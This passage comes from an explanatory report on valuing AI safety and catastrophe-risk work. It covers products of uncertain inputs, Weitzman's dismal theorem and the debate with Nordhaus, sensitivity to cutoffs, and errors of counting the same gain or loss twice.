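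Counting more beneficiaries does not necessarily raise the total value. Leigh mentions an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they thrive, and that total animal welfare may already be negative. On that view, human survival could matter to animals mainly because people might one day reduce their suffering.

### Averages driven by rare extremes

Estimates of the value of safety work usually multiply several uncertain numbers. Suppose there are three, each with a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 100. The mean of each is 10.9. If they are independent, their product has a mean of 10.9³, or about 1,295, but a 73% chance of being 1. More than three quarters of that mean comes from the 1-in-1,000 case in which all three numbers are 100 (own arithmetic).

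A simulation with 100 random draws would miss that case nine times out of ten and give a far lower answer. Multiplying the means is correct only if the inputs are independent. If all three are high or low together, the mean of the product is about 100,000, or 77 times higher (own arithmetic).

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes such a chain for global warming. Nobody knows exactly how policies will affect emissions, how emissions will affect temperature or how temperature will affect welfare, and these uncertainties multiply. Averaging 22 studies, he put a 1% chance on a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C. When he modestly changed one link by including greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, for example from permafrost, he put the same 1% chance on warming of more than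 22°C.

### The dismal theorem

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, when the losses from a possible catastrophe have a fat-tailed distribution, the amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future can grow without limit.

The theorem has three main conditions. Risk aversion must not fade away as people get poorer. People must not know how widely outcomes are spread, and must have to infer it from limited observations, without prior knowledge that firmly rules out a very wide spread. And there must be no limit on how far consumption could fall. The second condition turns even a thin-tailed normal distribution into a fat-tailed one. More data make the middle of the distribution clearer, but disasters are rare, so people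 never learn enough about the extremes.

The table compares how fast probability falls with how fast harm grows when θ is 2. From one row to the next, the logarithm of the fall in consumption doubles and the probability drops to a sixteenth, as it might with a fat tail (own arithmetic).

| Consumption left | Relative probability | Value of one extra unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 | 55 | 55 |
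| 1.8% | 1/16 | 3,000 | 190 |
| 0.03% | 1/256 | 8.9 million | 35,000 |

Less likely outcomes add more to the average, so the sum never converges. If the distribution had a thin tail, the probability of these outcomes would eventually fall faster than their value rises.

Weitzman accepts that consumption cannot fall forever, because people die, and sets a minimum based on how much people value the survival of civilisation. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1%. Setting a minimum makes the answer finite, but lowering it from 1% to 0.1% raises the highest possible value of an extra unit of consumption from about 10,000 to about a million (own arithmetic). Nobody knows which minimum is right. The chatbot survey had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since its mean depended on the researchers'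 $500 cutoff.

Nordhaus (2010) accepted that cost-benefit analysis breaks down under Weitzman's conditions, but called those conditions "limited" and tried to establish how often they hold. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Nordhaus, Weitzman and Pindyck then contributed to a symposium on the subject, where Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

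Economists usually assume that catastrophes are not too fat-tailed, as Martin and Pindyck do in their 2015 model, which otherwise gives no finite answer. For their climate catastrophe, the assumption fails once θ reaches 5. Willingness to pay to avert it rises from 4.8% of consumption at θ = 2 to 18% at θ = 4, which suggests that the result is sensitive to θ even before the model breaks down.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree more about how to use Weitzman's theorem than about its mathematics. The theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending on AI safety, because it concerns the value of a guaranteed unit of consumption in the worst case, which no safety project can deliver. If everyone died, people now alive would lose a great deal but not an infinite amount, so the expected loss is infinite only if an analyst also puts no limit on the value of future lives. Weitzman is still right that an analyst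 who cuts off the worst outcomes should say where, and show how the answer changes if the cut-off moves. A fat tail is no reason to prefer a cautious policy if that policy has one too, for example because delay leaves people exposed to other dangers.

### Counting the same gain twice

The customer in the first section bought eight hours of AI assistance for $16 and would have paid $48, so her surplus was $32. If the company spent $10 on electricity, chips and staff to serve her, society gains $48 − $10 = $38, of which $32 goes to her and $6 to the company. An analyst who adds the company's revenue ($16), the consumer surplus ($32) and the contribution to GDP ($16) gets $64. This total is too high because it counts the same $16 twice, as revenue and as GDP, and $10 of that $16 only covers costs.

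A similar mistake is easy to make when businesses buy AI. If a law firm buys $16 of AI and bills its clients $30 more as a result, GDP rises by $30. The AI company accounts for $16 of that and the law firm for the other $14. Adding the AI company's revenue to the law firm's extra billings gives $46, which counts the $16 twice. Adding an AI company's market value to its profits also counts the profits twice, because investors pay for its shares in the expectation of those profits.

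Estimates of catastrophe costs can also count the same loss twice. The VSL already includes the consumption a person loses by dying, so adding lost GDP to the value of lost lives counts much of that consumption again. Forty years of US output at today's $31 trillion a year is about $1,240 trillion without discounting. Adding it to lives worth $3,300 trillion would inflate the loss by up to 38% (own arithmetic). The harm from a virus that terrorists design with AI's help may also be counted in the estimates for both AI and pandemics.

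Organisations that work on the same problem can each claim the full benefit. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe falls by one percentage point only if one team finds a flaw in an AI system and another repairs it. Each team can truthfully say that the risk would not have fallen without it, so a donor who adds up their reports will count a reduction of two points. If instead two teams find the same flaw and either would have been enough, neither made a difference given the other's work, and the donor's sum is zero even though the risk fell by a point.
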